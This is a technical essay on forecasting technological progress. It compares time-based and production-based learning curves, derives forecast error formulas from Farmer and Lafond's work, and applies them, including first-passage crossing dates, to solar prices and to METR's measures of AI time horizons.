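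Their own results, like those of Nagy and colleagues, do not support such a strong conclusion. The samples may explain part of the difference, since Alberth deliberately chose technologies that were still growing. Alberth also warns that a small error in the learning rate can greatly change the break-even point, where a new technology becomes as cheap as the old one. Suppose cost has to fall to a fifth of its present level. If it falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, this takes 7.2 doublings. If it falls 18%, this takes 8.1 doublings, or almost twice as much production.

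Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* that time better describes long-run progress across many designs, while experience may suit a single design in one factory. In all 28 fields of technology they studied, performance closely fitted an exponential trend in time. When they replaced time with the number of patents, as a measure of effort, fewer than half of the fields fitted as well. Performance grew exponentially even in fields where patenting did not. AI looks more like the case of many designs than that of a single design, because developers keep replacing their models with new ones. But a good fit to past data is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, and patents are only a rough proxy for production.

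There is also the possibility that lower costs cause higher production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, gives an example in which experience has no effect at all. Costs fall by 1% a year for outside reasons, and demand would grow by 4% a year at constant prices. Each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%, so production grows by 5% a year. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will find an exponent of 1/5, or 0.2, and report that each doubling cuts cost by 13%. In general,

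measured exponent = (h + b·z) / (ε·h + z)

where h is the rate of outside progress, b is the true learning exponent, z is the growth of demand at constant prices, and ε is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. (Nordhaus writes the exponents as positive numbers.) If the true exponent in the example were 0.25, the analyst would measure 0.4. The measured value is generally correct only when h is zero.

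An obvious remedy is to include both time and cumulative production in the equation. Nordhaus tried this on 34 American industries and got very unstable results. The exponents estimated with a time trend had almost no correlation (0.009) with those estimated without one. Even without the trend, only four industries had an exponent between 0 and 0.5, the range Nordhaus considers plausible. These industries are as broad as farming and air transportation, which makes this a harsher test than one on single products. But single products have the same problem, because their cumulative production also grows too smoothly to separate its effect from that of time.

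Reverse causation is a smaller problem for a forecast than for a policy. If prices and sales keep affecting each other as before, the old curve will still fit, whatever the cause. But in Nordhaus's first example, a government could not lower costs by paying for extra production.

### Evidence from wartime factories

To separate the causes, researchers need a case in which production changed sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American arms production during the Second World War. Military need determined most orders, and output rose steeply before leveling off and falling. Ford began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The labor needed per car still fell more or less continuously, which is hard to explain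 if cost depends only on the current rate of production, as Goddard proposed.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of records and fitted an equation with both drivers:

change in log cost = α + β × (change in log cumulative production) + noise

The constant α is the progress that comes with time alone. Dividing it by the total rate of decline gives the share due to time.

| Records | Average fall per month | Share due to time |
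|---|---|---|
| Labor per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | 6.6% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 0.8% | 54% |

In the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), they conclude that time and experience mattered in roughly similar proportions.

The split is only approximate. In the contract price data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch is allowed its own time trend. The shares also depend on estimates of how much of each product factories had made before the war. Mishina's study of the B-17, however, is evidence against a time trend, since productivity at the Boeing plant stopped growing when production slowed. The share due to time also includes everything other than experience with the product, and some of that, such as military research, might not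 have happened without the war.

Even a rough split is useful in the solar example. If half of the past price decline came with time and half with production, halving the growth of production would slow the yearly change from −0.121 to −0.091. The $1.00 panel would then cost 40 cents after ten years, between the 30 cents forecast from time alone and the 55 cents forecast from production alone.

### What counts as production in AI

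AI developers do not produce identical units, so a forecaster needs a substitute for cumulative production. Three candidates are training compute, chips and tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write).

| Stand-in | What it assumes | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative training compute | Ability comes from training, and developers learn by doing more of it | Forecasting new abilities | Leaves out better algorithms and data |
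| Computing power of all AI chips shipped | Hardware limits progress, and a steady share of it goes to training and research | Forecasting the price of computing power | Counts chips that serve customers the same as chips that train models |
| Tokens served to users | Developers learn from use, or use pays for their research | Forecasting the price of existing abilities | Lower prices raise use, so reverse causation is likely |

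Tokens are the closest equivalent to airplanes sold, but a token from a new model is not the same product as one from an old model. Training compute makes more sense for forecasting new abilities, because developers have to train a model before anyone can use it. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee showing that a technology can improve considerably before much of it has been produced. This is a reason not to use chips shipped or tokens served to forecast abilities that nobody can buy yet.

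Training compute has grown so fast that most of its running total comes from the latest year. If each year's compute is five times the previous year's, the rate Epoch AI finds for frontier language models, all the earlier years together add only a quarter to the latest year's figure (1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1/4). The total therefore stays at about 1.25 times the latest year's figure, and both grow at the same rate. As a result, we can't tell from AI's record so far whether accumulated experience (Wright's law) or current scale (Goddard's law) matters more.

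Sahal's identity can still turn a forecast based on time into one based on compute. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months means the logarithm of the time horizon rises by μ = 2.31 a year. Here μ is positive because capability rises, whereas cost would fall. Fivefold annual growth in training compute gives r = log 5 = 1.61. Dividing μ by r gives ω = 1.44, so a doubling of compute has coincided with a time horizon about 2.7 times as long. The table shows how long it would take to go from a 40-hour to a 2,000-hour horizon if compute grew more slowly. Growth would slow to the 3.6-fold rate if training runs stopped getting longer, and the 2.2-fold rate is half the present one on a logarithmic scale.

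| Yearly growth in training compute | Forecast from time | Forecast from compute | Half from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 3.6× | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 2.2× | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 2.3 years |

The exponent of 1.44 includes the effects of everything that improved alongside compute, such as algorithms and training data. Attributing it all to compute would repeat the error of the analyst in Nordhaus's example, who attributed outside progress to learning. The exponent also depends on the period chosen. The compute trend starts in 2020, while the 3.6-month doubling time is recent. METR's original doubling time of seven months would give an exponent of 0.74.

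### How scaling laws differ from Wright's law

AI researchers already use scaling laws to relate performance to compute. Under these laws, a neural network's error falls as a power of the training data, the number of adjustable parameters or the training compute. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes them as Wright's curve "with tokens in place of aircraft". As with Wright's law, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and each doubling of the input cuts the error by a fixed percentage. The exponents have stayed stable while data, parameters and compute grew by a factor of 100,000 to a million.

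Novikov suggests a reason for the resemblance. Imagine a learner that encounters situations at random and can handle any that it has encountered before. After t encounters, its chance of failing on the next one is

Σ p(k) · (1 − p(k))^t

where p(k) is the frequency of situation k and the sum covers all situations. The learner soon masters the common situations, and after that most of its failures come from rare ones. If the frequencies follow a power law, with a long tail of rare cases, the failure rate falls as a power law too. If all situations are equally common, it falls exponentially. The shape of the curve thus depends mainly on the task. Novikov adds that quite different mechanisms can produce the same shape, so the likeness does not show that factories and neural networks improve for the same reasons. The model also leaves out generalization, the ability to handle new situations that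 resemble old ones, which is central to machine learning.

For forecasting, the differences between Wright's law and scaling laws matter more than their resemblance. Wright's law covers years of an industry's production, during which engineers change designs, tools and methods. A scaling law is fitted to training runs that use the same method, so it leaves out progress in the method. Its compute is also the amount used in a single run, not the industry's cumulative total. The fiftieth airplane is cheaper because of what the manufacturer learned from the first 49, but a run of 10^25 FLOP with a given method should produce the same error whether it is a company's first or its fiftieth.

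Scaling laws have better evidence about cause and effect. Researchers can train a series of models that differ only in scale, so they know the extra compute caused the lower error. Nobody can run such an experiment on the world's solar industry, and the wartime records are only a substitute. But the error in a scaling law usually measures how well a model predicts text, which doesn't show whether the model can finish a week-long software project.

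### A rule for choosing

Time is the better driver when inputs have grown steadily and seem likely to keep doing so. It requires no separate forecast of production or compute, and the hindcasts suggest that forecasts based on it are only slightly less accurate. Lafond and colleagues give the same advice for business-as-usual conditions.

Production or compute is a better driver than time when investment may change course or when someone wants to judge a policy. Suppose a government is considering a limit on the size of training runs. A forecast based on time would show no delay because its formula doesn't include compute. One based on compute would probably exaggerate the delay, because its exponent also includes the effect of better algorithms. The forecaster can project compute with and without the limit, and calculate when AI reaches the capability in each case, first attributing all past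 progress to compute and then attributing half of it to time. The even split is a rough guide from wartime factories and may be wrong for AI.

If it is unclear whether inputs will keep growing steadily, the forecaster can calculate one date from time and another from compute. If the dates are a few months apart, the forecaster does not need to choose a driver yet. If they are years apart, the forecast depends mainly on future investment, and the forecaster should publish the assumed path of compute along with the date.

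## Fitting the trend and calculating how wrong it may be

After choosing a measure and a driver, a forecaster fits the trend and calculates how far the forecast is likely to miss. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this error and checked it against the cost records of 53 technologies. They used time as the driver, which simplifies the mathematics. The formula for Wright's law is nearly the same.

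### Shocks that last

Like Lafond and colleagues, Farmer and Lafond model yearly changes instead of fitting a line through the costs. Statisticians call this form of the generalized Moore's law a random walk with drift:

log price = last year's log price + μ + n

Here n is the year's shock, which has a permanent effect on the price rather than the temporary one it would have under a fitted line. If a shortage makes this year's price 20% higher than expected, every later price is also 20% higher than it would have been without the shortage.

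The choice matters more for longer forecasts. Under the random walk, a forecast ten years ahead accumulates ten independent shocks. Their variances add, so if each shock has a standard deviation of K, the total has a variance of 10K² and a standard deviation of about 3.2K. With a fitted line, a forecaster who knew the slope exactly would expect no larger an error in the tenth year than in the first, which is hard to believe of any real price.

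Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times. They could not test directly whether the shocks in each record were permanent, because many records cover only 15 or 20 years.

### Estimating the drift and the volatility

A forecaster needs m yearly changes in log cost, which takes m + 1 years of data. Here is an invented product whose price, after inflation, falls from $100 to $60 in five years:

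| Year | Price | Change in log price | Difference from the average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | | |
| 1 | $90 | −0.105 | −0.003 |
| 2 | $85 | −0.057 | +0.045 |
| 3 | $72 | −0.166 | −0.064 |
| 4 | $66 | −0.087 | +0.015 |
| 5 | $60 | −0.095 | +0.007 |

The drift μ is the average change, −0.511 / 5 = −0.102. The prices in between cancel out of this average, so

μ = (last log price − first log price) / m

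The volatility K measures how much the changes scatter around the average:

K² = sum of squared differences / (m − 1)

The squared differences add up to 0.0064. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a K of 0.040. (The divisor is 4 and not 5 because the average came from the same five changes, which makes them look slightly less scattered than they are.)

The point forecast starts from the latest price and continues at the estimated drift. Five more years at a drift of −0.102 multiply the price by 0.6, so the forecast is $36. This is a median, so the actual price is equally likely to be higher or lower.

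Only the first and last prices affect the drift, so dividing seven years of AI results into 84 monthly changes would give the same estimated drift, with no more certainty. More frequent data would improve only the estimate of K. Any error in the latest reading carries over into the forecast for every later date, and METR's time horizons for recent models are often uncertain by a factor of two.

### Two sources of error

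A forecast τ years ahead misses by

error = τ × (true μ − estimated μ) + sum of the next τ shocks

The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies that variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m. The future shocks contribute K²τ. Past shocks distort the drift and future shocks push the price off course, and since the two sets are independent, their variances add:

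error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

At short lead times, most of the error comes from future shocks and grows with the square root of τ. The error in the drift contributes equally when τ equals m, meaning the forecast covers as long a period as the past record. At longer lead times, the drift error is larger, and the total error grows almost in proportion to τ. In the example, τ and m are both 5, so the variance is 0.0016 × 10 = 0.016 and the standard deviation is 0.126, a typical miss of about 13%.

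That figure is too small because it treats K as known. Five changes may happen to vary little, and a forecaster who relies on them will publish a range that is much too narrow. Farmer and Lafond therefore replace the normal distribution with the Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which looks similar but puts more probability on large misses. This multiplies the average squared error by (m − 1) / (m − 3), which doubles it with five changes and raises it by only 7% with 33.

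Shocks may also be correlated, so that a bad year tends to follow a bad year. One reason is that a yearly figure is often an average over the year. If a price jumps in July and stays up, half of the jump appears in this year's average and the other half in next year's. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock recur in the following year:

change in log cost = μ + v + θ × (last year's v)

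Their preferred value for θ is 0.63. With correlated shocks, the error variance becomes

K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

Lafond and colleagues show that when both the record and the lead time are long, a forecaster can multiply the earlier formula by (1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²). For a θ of 0.63, this factor is 1.9, which makes the range of likely errors 38% wider.

The table shows how each allowance widens the 95% range for the invented product. The last row is approximate because the formula for correlated shocks is imprecise when m is as small as 5.

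| What the forecaster allows for | 95% range for the price in five years (median $36) |
|---|---|
| Future shocks only | $30 to $43 |
| Also the error in μ | $28 to $46 |
| Also the error in K | $25 to $51 |
| Also correlated shocks | $23 to $56 |

### The formula for Wright's law

When production is the driver, the forecaster estimates the exponent ω instead of the drift. Lafond and colleagues find that

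error variance = σ² × (τ + F² / S)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise around Wright's law, F is the total growth in log cumulative production over the forecast period, and S is the sum of the squares of its past yearly growth.

If cumulative production grows by the same amount r every year, then F is τ × r and S is m × r². The r's cancel, so F²/S becomes τ²/m and the formula matches the one for time. This result is the counterpart of Sahal's identity for errors.

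Uneven past growth makes the forecast more precise, because a year of unusually high or low production gives more information about ω. The benefit is small for solar panels. Their yearly growth in log cumulative production averaged 0.318 with a standard deviation of 0.133, and this variation reduces the F²/S term by about 15%.

A change in future growth has a larger effect. If growth doubles, F doubles and the term quadruples, and if growth halves, the term falls to a quarter. A forecast that assumes a boom in AI investment therefore needs a wider range than one that assumes growth as usual, even if the boom is certain. If it isn't, the forecaster has to add the uncertainty about investment separately, because the formula treats future production as known.

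### Testing the formula on 6,391 forecasts

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology and every possible past year, they estimated μ and K from the latest five changes and forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead. They chose this very short window to get as many tests as possible, and it produced 6,391 forecasts.

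A 20% forecast error is large for milk but ordinary for transistors. To compare errors across technologies, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the K estimated at the time of the forecast, and then by the growth in errors that the formula predicts for that lead time. If the formula is right, the rescaled errors should all follow the same Student t distribution, regardless of technology or lead time.

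With θ set to 0.63, the real forecast errors closely matched the distribution the model predicted. Farmer and Lafond also simulated thousands of artificial databases that obeyed the model exactly, and the simulated errors often strayed at least as far from the expected distribution as the real ones did. The version without correlated shocks clearly failed, because it predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones.

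This is strong evidence with one weakness: they chose θ = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors as large as the observed ones. Estimates from the individual records, leaving out eight that looked unreliable, averaged only about 0.25, and the model failed the test with that value. So 0.63 probably makes up for other faults in the model as well as for correlated shocks. Still, adjusting one number could not have guaranteed a good match at 20 different lead times.

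The choice of model could be one such fault. *The structure of technological learning* compares models of the cost of equipment that splits water to make hydrogen. Several defensible models gave substantially different projections even with the same learning rate. The error formula allows for errors in μ and K but assumes that the model is right. The hindcasts are a partial safeguard because they use data from real technologies, which need not follow the model.

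In the tests, forecast errors shrank as the window of data grew from 4 changes to 16, roughly as expected if each technology's drift and volatility stay constant. Farmer and Lafond conclude that the longest available window is best, though few of their records were long enough to test windows above 16.

Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but there is less evidence because fewer records are that long.

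Long records also have a disproportionate influence, because the number of forecasts from a record grows with the square of its length until the 20-year limit takes effect. American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, about a fifth. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight does not change the overall result.

### A solar forecast and its score so far

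Solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and 82 cents in 2013. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price in 2030 from 33 yearly changes, with a μ of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. (The −0.121 that Lafond and colleagues later estimated comes from a longer record.) The calculation takes four steps:

1. The lead time is 17 years, so the expected change in the log price is 17 × −0.10 = −1.7. The median forecast is 82 cents × e^−1.7, or 15 cents.
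2. The growth factor τ + τ²/m is 17 + 289/33 = 25.8. Correlated shocks raise it to 47.4.
3. The standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √47.4 = 1.03.
4. For the price not to have fallen at all, the error would have to be at least +1.7, which is 1.65 standard deviations. In a normal distribution the chance of this is 5%.

This matches the figure of about 5% that Farmer and Lafond published. Without the correction for correlated shocks, the chance would be only 1.3%. The same steps give a forecast for 2026, which we can already compare with actual prices:

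| Price per watt in 2013 dollars | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 22¢ | 15¢ |
| 80% range | 7¢ to 68¢ | 4¢ to 56¢ |
| 95% range | 4¢ to $1.21 | 2¢ to $1.13 |

In late August 2026 a standard Chinese module for export cost 10.8 cents per watt, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices rise on upstream cost pressure* (2026). If the general US price level has risen by about 40% since 2013, that is 7.7 cents in 2013 dollars, which is 1.2 standard deviations below the forecast median. Under the forecast, a price that low or lower had a chance of about 11%, so the outcome is just inside the 80% range. The log price fell by about 0.18 a year, almost twice the forecast drift.

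The result depends on which price the scorer uses. S&P Global (2026) reports that similar modules delivered in the United States averaged 34.4 cents in the first quarter of 2026, about three times the Chinese export price. In 2013 dollars that is 25 cents, very close to the median forecast. The original record tracked the industry's average selling price, and neither figure measures exactly the same thing. China makes most of the world's modules, so its export price is probably the closer match.

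The forecast's score also depends on which date's price is used. In November 2025, the Chinese benchmark was 8.8 cents, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide* (2025), and the forecast gave a price that low or lower only about a 5% chance. By April, it was 11.9 cents (pv magazine, 2026). The 35% rise came around the time that China canceled a tax rebate for exporters, and in five months it reached about two standard deviations of a whole year's change. *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (Shanghai Metals Market, 2026) reports that by the end of September, export prices had partly recovered from an August low but were still below their early July level. Since Farmer and Lafond forecast yearly prices, a fair score should use an average over the year.

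A single outcome inside the range is weak evidence that the range has the right width. But the 5% risk of no price fall by 2030 has become negligible, because the Chinese price would have to rise more than tenfold in four years.

The same method gives the chance that one technology becomes cheaper than another. The forecaster forecasts the difference between their log prices, and if the shocks to each are independent, the variances add. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar power that cost a third as much in 2013 and showed no trend. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper after 11 years, which is log 3 divided by solar's yearly fall of 0.10 in log price. If the rival's price is more volatile, that date stays the same, but the odds change more slowly before and after it. A similar calculation could compare the price of an AI service with a human wage.

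### Trend models against expert forecasts

Other energy technologies besides solar also beat their forecasts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert judgments with four models of this kind, which used either time or the amount of a technology installed. They made forecasts for six energy technologies as if from several past years, and compared them with the actual costs in 2019.

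The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research center CMCC, reports that the models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models', even though the experts' earlier ranges had often missed the actual cost.

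Both methods underestimated progress, with median cost forecasts above the actual cost for five of six technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes across the whole energy sector, driven by public policy and by social and market forces. The six technologies shared the same decade and many of the same policies, so they are not six independent tests, and the result is less general than it looks. The longest lead time was ten years. Meng and colleagues also warn against concluding that models usually beat experts.

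The miss was also in the opposite direction from those in the long-range hindcasts, where progress was slightly slower than forecast. Forecasters therefore have no good reason to add a fixed correction for optimism or pessimism. Experts have also erred in both directions. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

Experts can still help when a technology's record is too short to fit a trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex each component was and how much it had to be customized, rather than what it would cost in the future. They used the answers to choose a range of learning rates from technologies with similar traits. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost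 ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Nobody has shown that this approach works for AI, where it is less obvious which traits to rate.

### Faster technologies are noisier

Farmer and Lafond compared the drift and volatility of their 53 technologies and found that faster improvement comes with larger shocks. The best straight line is

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (rate of improvement)

where the rate is μ without its minus sign. The line accounts for 87% of the variation in K. They had no reason to expect this relationship and offer two possible explanations. Investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, as they do in financial markets, or rapid improvement may amplify whatever fluctuations occur.

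| Technology | Rate of improvement | Measured K | K from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (United States) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The 87% overstates how secure the fit is for fast technologies. Forty-eight of the 53 technologies have rates of 0.12 or less, so the upper part of the line depends on the other five (laser diodes and the last four in the table). Transistors were also much steadier than the line predicts.

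AI is further out still. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is a rate of 2.31 a year, nearly three times that of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the database. At that distance the answer depends on the shape of the curve. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a power law, K = 0.51 × rate^0.72, which bends below the straight line at high speeds:

| METR doubling time | Rate of improvement | K from the straight line | K from the power law |
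|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.19 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 3.6 months | 2.31 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours today and the median forecast for next year is 400 hours. With a K of 0.93, the range within one standard deviation of the forecast is about 160 to 1,000 hours. With a K of 1.78, it is about 70 to 2,400 hours. Both ranges leave out the error in the drift and the extra variance from correlated shocks in later years, so a full calculation for several years ahead would give a wider range.

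Such wide ranges are a reason not to forecast precisely how capable AI will be on a given date. The range of dates for reaching a given level can be narrower, because a technology that improves tenfold a year crosses even a wide range of capability quickly. The relationship is only a starting point, because AI's own yearly changes are better evidence of its volatility. But there are so few of them that a low estimate of K could easily be luck. If a forecaster's estimate is far below 0.93, the record of other technologies is a reason to widen the range.

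### Which technologies the database leaves out

All these results depend on a database that is far from a random sample. Farmer and Lafond chose records mainly because they were available, and most had already appeared in studies of learning curves. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are in the chemicals category, which includes metals such as aluminum. Many of those records come from one book published by the Boston Consulting Group in 1972. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 others that showed no significant improvement, including corn, crude oil and nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, concede it probably has a "strong sample bias".

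Farmer and Lafond reply that errors still grew with lead time in the same way when they removed a random half of the technologies, a test they repeated 10,000 times. They argue that better data would probably give better forecasts, because some of their units changed over time. For example, a television set from the end of the record was a much better product than one from the start. Their records also include several broken trends, so the measured errors already reflect some breaks. Nagy and colleagues add that information technologies "are not special" in the form of their progress and differ only in how fast they progress.

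Removing technologies at random shows that no small group drives the result, but it can't show what happened to technologies that never entered the database. The test for significant improvement also used each technology's whole record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known which technologies would still count as improving decades later. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled for twenty might have failed the test and been dropped from the sample, along with its worst forecasts. The hindcasts may therefore understate how often steady trends end, which is one of the main risks in any AI forecast.

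The evidence is also thin for the cases most relevant to AI. The five fast technologies supply only 1,041 of the 6,391 forecasts, about one in six, and 880 of those 1,041 are for two kinds of chip, transistors and DRAM. Lafond and colleagues mention only a few records, including those for milk and cars, that measure performance instead of cost.

The rule for how errors grow with lead time held for products as different as milk and memory chips, so it is the part of the method most likely to work for AI. A forecaster has less reason to assume that the errors for AI will be the same size as for other products, and should estimate μ and K from AI's own record.

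## Turning the error distribution into a crossing date and scoring it

The error formulas give a range of values for a measure on a chosen date, but a planner usually wants a range of dates for reaching a chosen threshold. To get those dates, a forecaster has to distinguish the chance that the measure is above the threshold on a given date from the larger chance that it has crossed the threshold by then.

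A price that has crossed a threshold may not stay below it. The Chinese export price of solar rose from 8.8 cents per watt in November 2025 to 11.9 cents in April 2026, so by April it had crossed a 10-cent threshold but was no longer below it. When Farmer and Lafond compared solar power with a hypothetical rival technology, they calculated the chance that solar would be cheaper in a given year, which is what a buyer in that year needs. A forecast of when AI will *first* reach some level must instead estimate the date of the first crossing.

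### The first-passage formula

Statisticians call the first time a random process reaches a threshold its first passage time or first hitting time. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews uses of this concept, from hospital stays to stock prices. One example is Lancaster's 1972 model of how long a strike lasts. In the model, the gap between management's and labor's positions moves up and down but tends to shrink, and the strike ends when the gap first reaches zero.

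A forecast of AI capability has the same form. The gap d is the logarithm of the threshold minus the logarithm of today's level. It shrinks by the drift μ in an average year, with yearly shocks of typical size K.

In the simplest case, where the measure has no drift, Singpurwalla (2006) shows in *On competing risk and degradation processes* that the chance of having crossed the threshold by a given date is exactly twice the chance of being above it on that date. A measure that has just reached the threshold is equally likely to be above or below it later, so for every path that ends above the threshold, there is an equally likely one that crossed it and fell back.

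Upward drift makes falling back less likely. If the forecaster knows μ and K, the formula is

chance of having crossed by τ = Φ((μτ − d) / (K√τ)) + e^(2μd/K²) × Φ(−(μτ + d) / (K√τ))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than z. The first term is the chance of being above the threshold at τ, and the second is the chance of having crossed it and fallen back.

The resulting distribution of dates is the inverse Gaussian. It has an early peak and a long tail of late dates. As *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025) explains, it has only two free parameters, a mean and a shape. In the notation used here, these are

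mean = d / μ and shape = d² / K²

The variance of the crossing date is the cube of the mean divided by the shape parameter, or dK²/μ³. Singpurwalla's paper misprints this formula. Doubling d, μ and K together leaves the distribution of dates unchanged, so the forecaster can't work out K from a list of past crossing dates and has to estimate it from the measure itself.

### A forecast of the 16-hour mark

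Suppose that in late November 2025 a forecaster wanted to know when the 50% time horizon in METR's record would reach 16 hours. Nobody published this forecast at the time, and the arithmetic is original. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. METR's long-run doubling time of 7 months gives a μ of 1.19 a year, and the straight line relating drift to volatility gives a K of 0.92. The record from 2019 to 2025 contains six yearly changes, so m is 6.

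1. The gap d is log(16/5), or 1.163.
2. Dividing by the drift gives 0.98 years, so the point forecast is mid-November 2026.
3. After four months, the expected rise is 0.396, which leaves a gap of 0.767.
4. The standard deviation of the error at four months is 0.92 × √(1/3 + (1/9)/6), or 0.546.
5. The remaining gap is therefore 1.41 standard deviations. The chance of being above 16 hours is 8% with a normal distribution and 11% with a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom.
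6. If the forecaster knows the drift, the first-passage formula gives a 7.4% chance of being above the threshold and 4.4% of having crossed it and fallen back. The chance of having crossed is about 12%.

In March 2026, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about four months after the starting date and eight months ahead of the point forecast. METR added the model to its chart on May 8. Under the forecast, an outcome this early had about a one-in-eight chance, so it was surprising but does not refute the forecast.

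With a doubling time of 4 months, μ rises to 2.08 and the point forecast moves to mid-June 2026. K also rises, because it depends on the drift. For each doubling time, the table gives K from the straight line and K from the power law that Farmer and Lafond fitted to the same data.

| Doubling time | K | Above 16 hours after four months (normal) | Same (Student t) | Crossed within four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
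| 7 months | 0.92 (line) | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| 7 months | 0.57 (power law) | 1% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 4 months | 1.60 (line) | 31% | 32% | 45% |
| 4 months | 0.86 (power law) | 18% | 20% | 24% |

The choice of K matters about as much as the doubling time. With the smaller K, the 7-month forecast gave the actual outcome only a 1 in 65 chance, which would be strong evidence against that forecast. A single early crossing can't show whether the true drift was faster than a 7-month doubling time implies or the shocks were larger.

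The percentages are rough, partly because the formulas describe yearly changes. Using them for four months assumes that shocks arrive evenly through the year, but new models arrive in jumps. Cotra notes that Anthropic released Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The example also leaves out the correction for correlated shocks because, with θ at 0.63 and m at 6, it gives an impossible negative variance for four months.

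The starting point was also uncertain. On version 1.1 of its suite, METR put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. At one doubling every 7 months, starting from the bottom of that range gives a crossing in May 2027, and starting from the top gives February 2026. Adding this error as if it were independent of the others raises the chance of being above from 8% to about 12%. This adjustment is probably too large, because METR tests successive models on many of the same tasks, and errors shared across models partly cancel.

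A forecaster working at the time would have had even less information. METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart on December 19, 2025, using the older suite, with an estimate of 289 minutes and an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The top of that interval, about 21 hours, was past the threshold.

The highest time horizon so far can't fall, since releasing a weaker model doesn't take away the stronger one. But a random walk with a μ of 1.19 and a K of 0.92 has a 10% chance of ending a year lower than it began. Singpurwalla handles a similar problem in engineering by treating damage as the highest level that a fluctuating measurement has reached. For AI, the random walk can represent the ability of the newest models, and the record is then the highest point the walk has reached. The first-passage formula applies directly in this case. But if the forecaster estimated μ and K from the record, the formula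 allows for falls that can't happen, and 12% is probably a little too high.

### From an error in the measure to an error in years

A quick way to get a range of dates is to divide the error in the measure by the drift:

error in years ≈ error in the log measure / μ

In the example, the standard deviation at the point forecast is 0.92 × √(0.98 + 0.96/6), or 0.98. Dividing by the drift, 1.19, gives 0.83 years, so the forecast is November 2026, give or take ten months. If the forecaster knows the drift exactly, the rule gives K√τ/μ, or nine months, which is also the exact standard deviation of the inverse Gaussian distribution.

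A given error shifts the crossing date less when the technology improves quickly. An error of 0.98 in the logarithm is a factor of 2.7, which is ten months of progress here. For solar panels, whose log price falls by about 0.10 a year, the same error would shift the crossing date by almost ten years.

The rule works less well for wide ranges because it treats early and late errors as equally large. In the example, a 95% range would start about eight months before the forecast was made. A forecaster who wants more than a rough figure can instead calculate the chance of crossing by each date and read the range from that.

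The dates are lopsided mainly because the drift is in the denominator. The standard error of the drift is K/√m, or 0.38 a year in the example. Ignoring future shocks, the crossing would then take:

| True drift | Months to the crossing |
|---|---|
| Two standard errors faster (1.94) | 7 |
| As estimated (1.19) | 12 |
| Two standard errors slower (0.44) | 32 |

The fast case is only about five months earlier than the central one, but the slow case is 20 months later. When the forecaster includes both the future shocks and the uncertain drift, the effect appears almost entirely at the late end:

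| Chance of having crossed | Months, if the drift is known | Months, if it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 90% | 23 | 26 |
| 99% | 46 | 76 |

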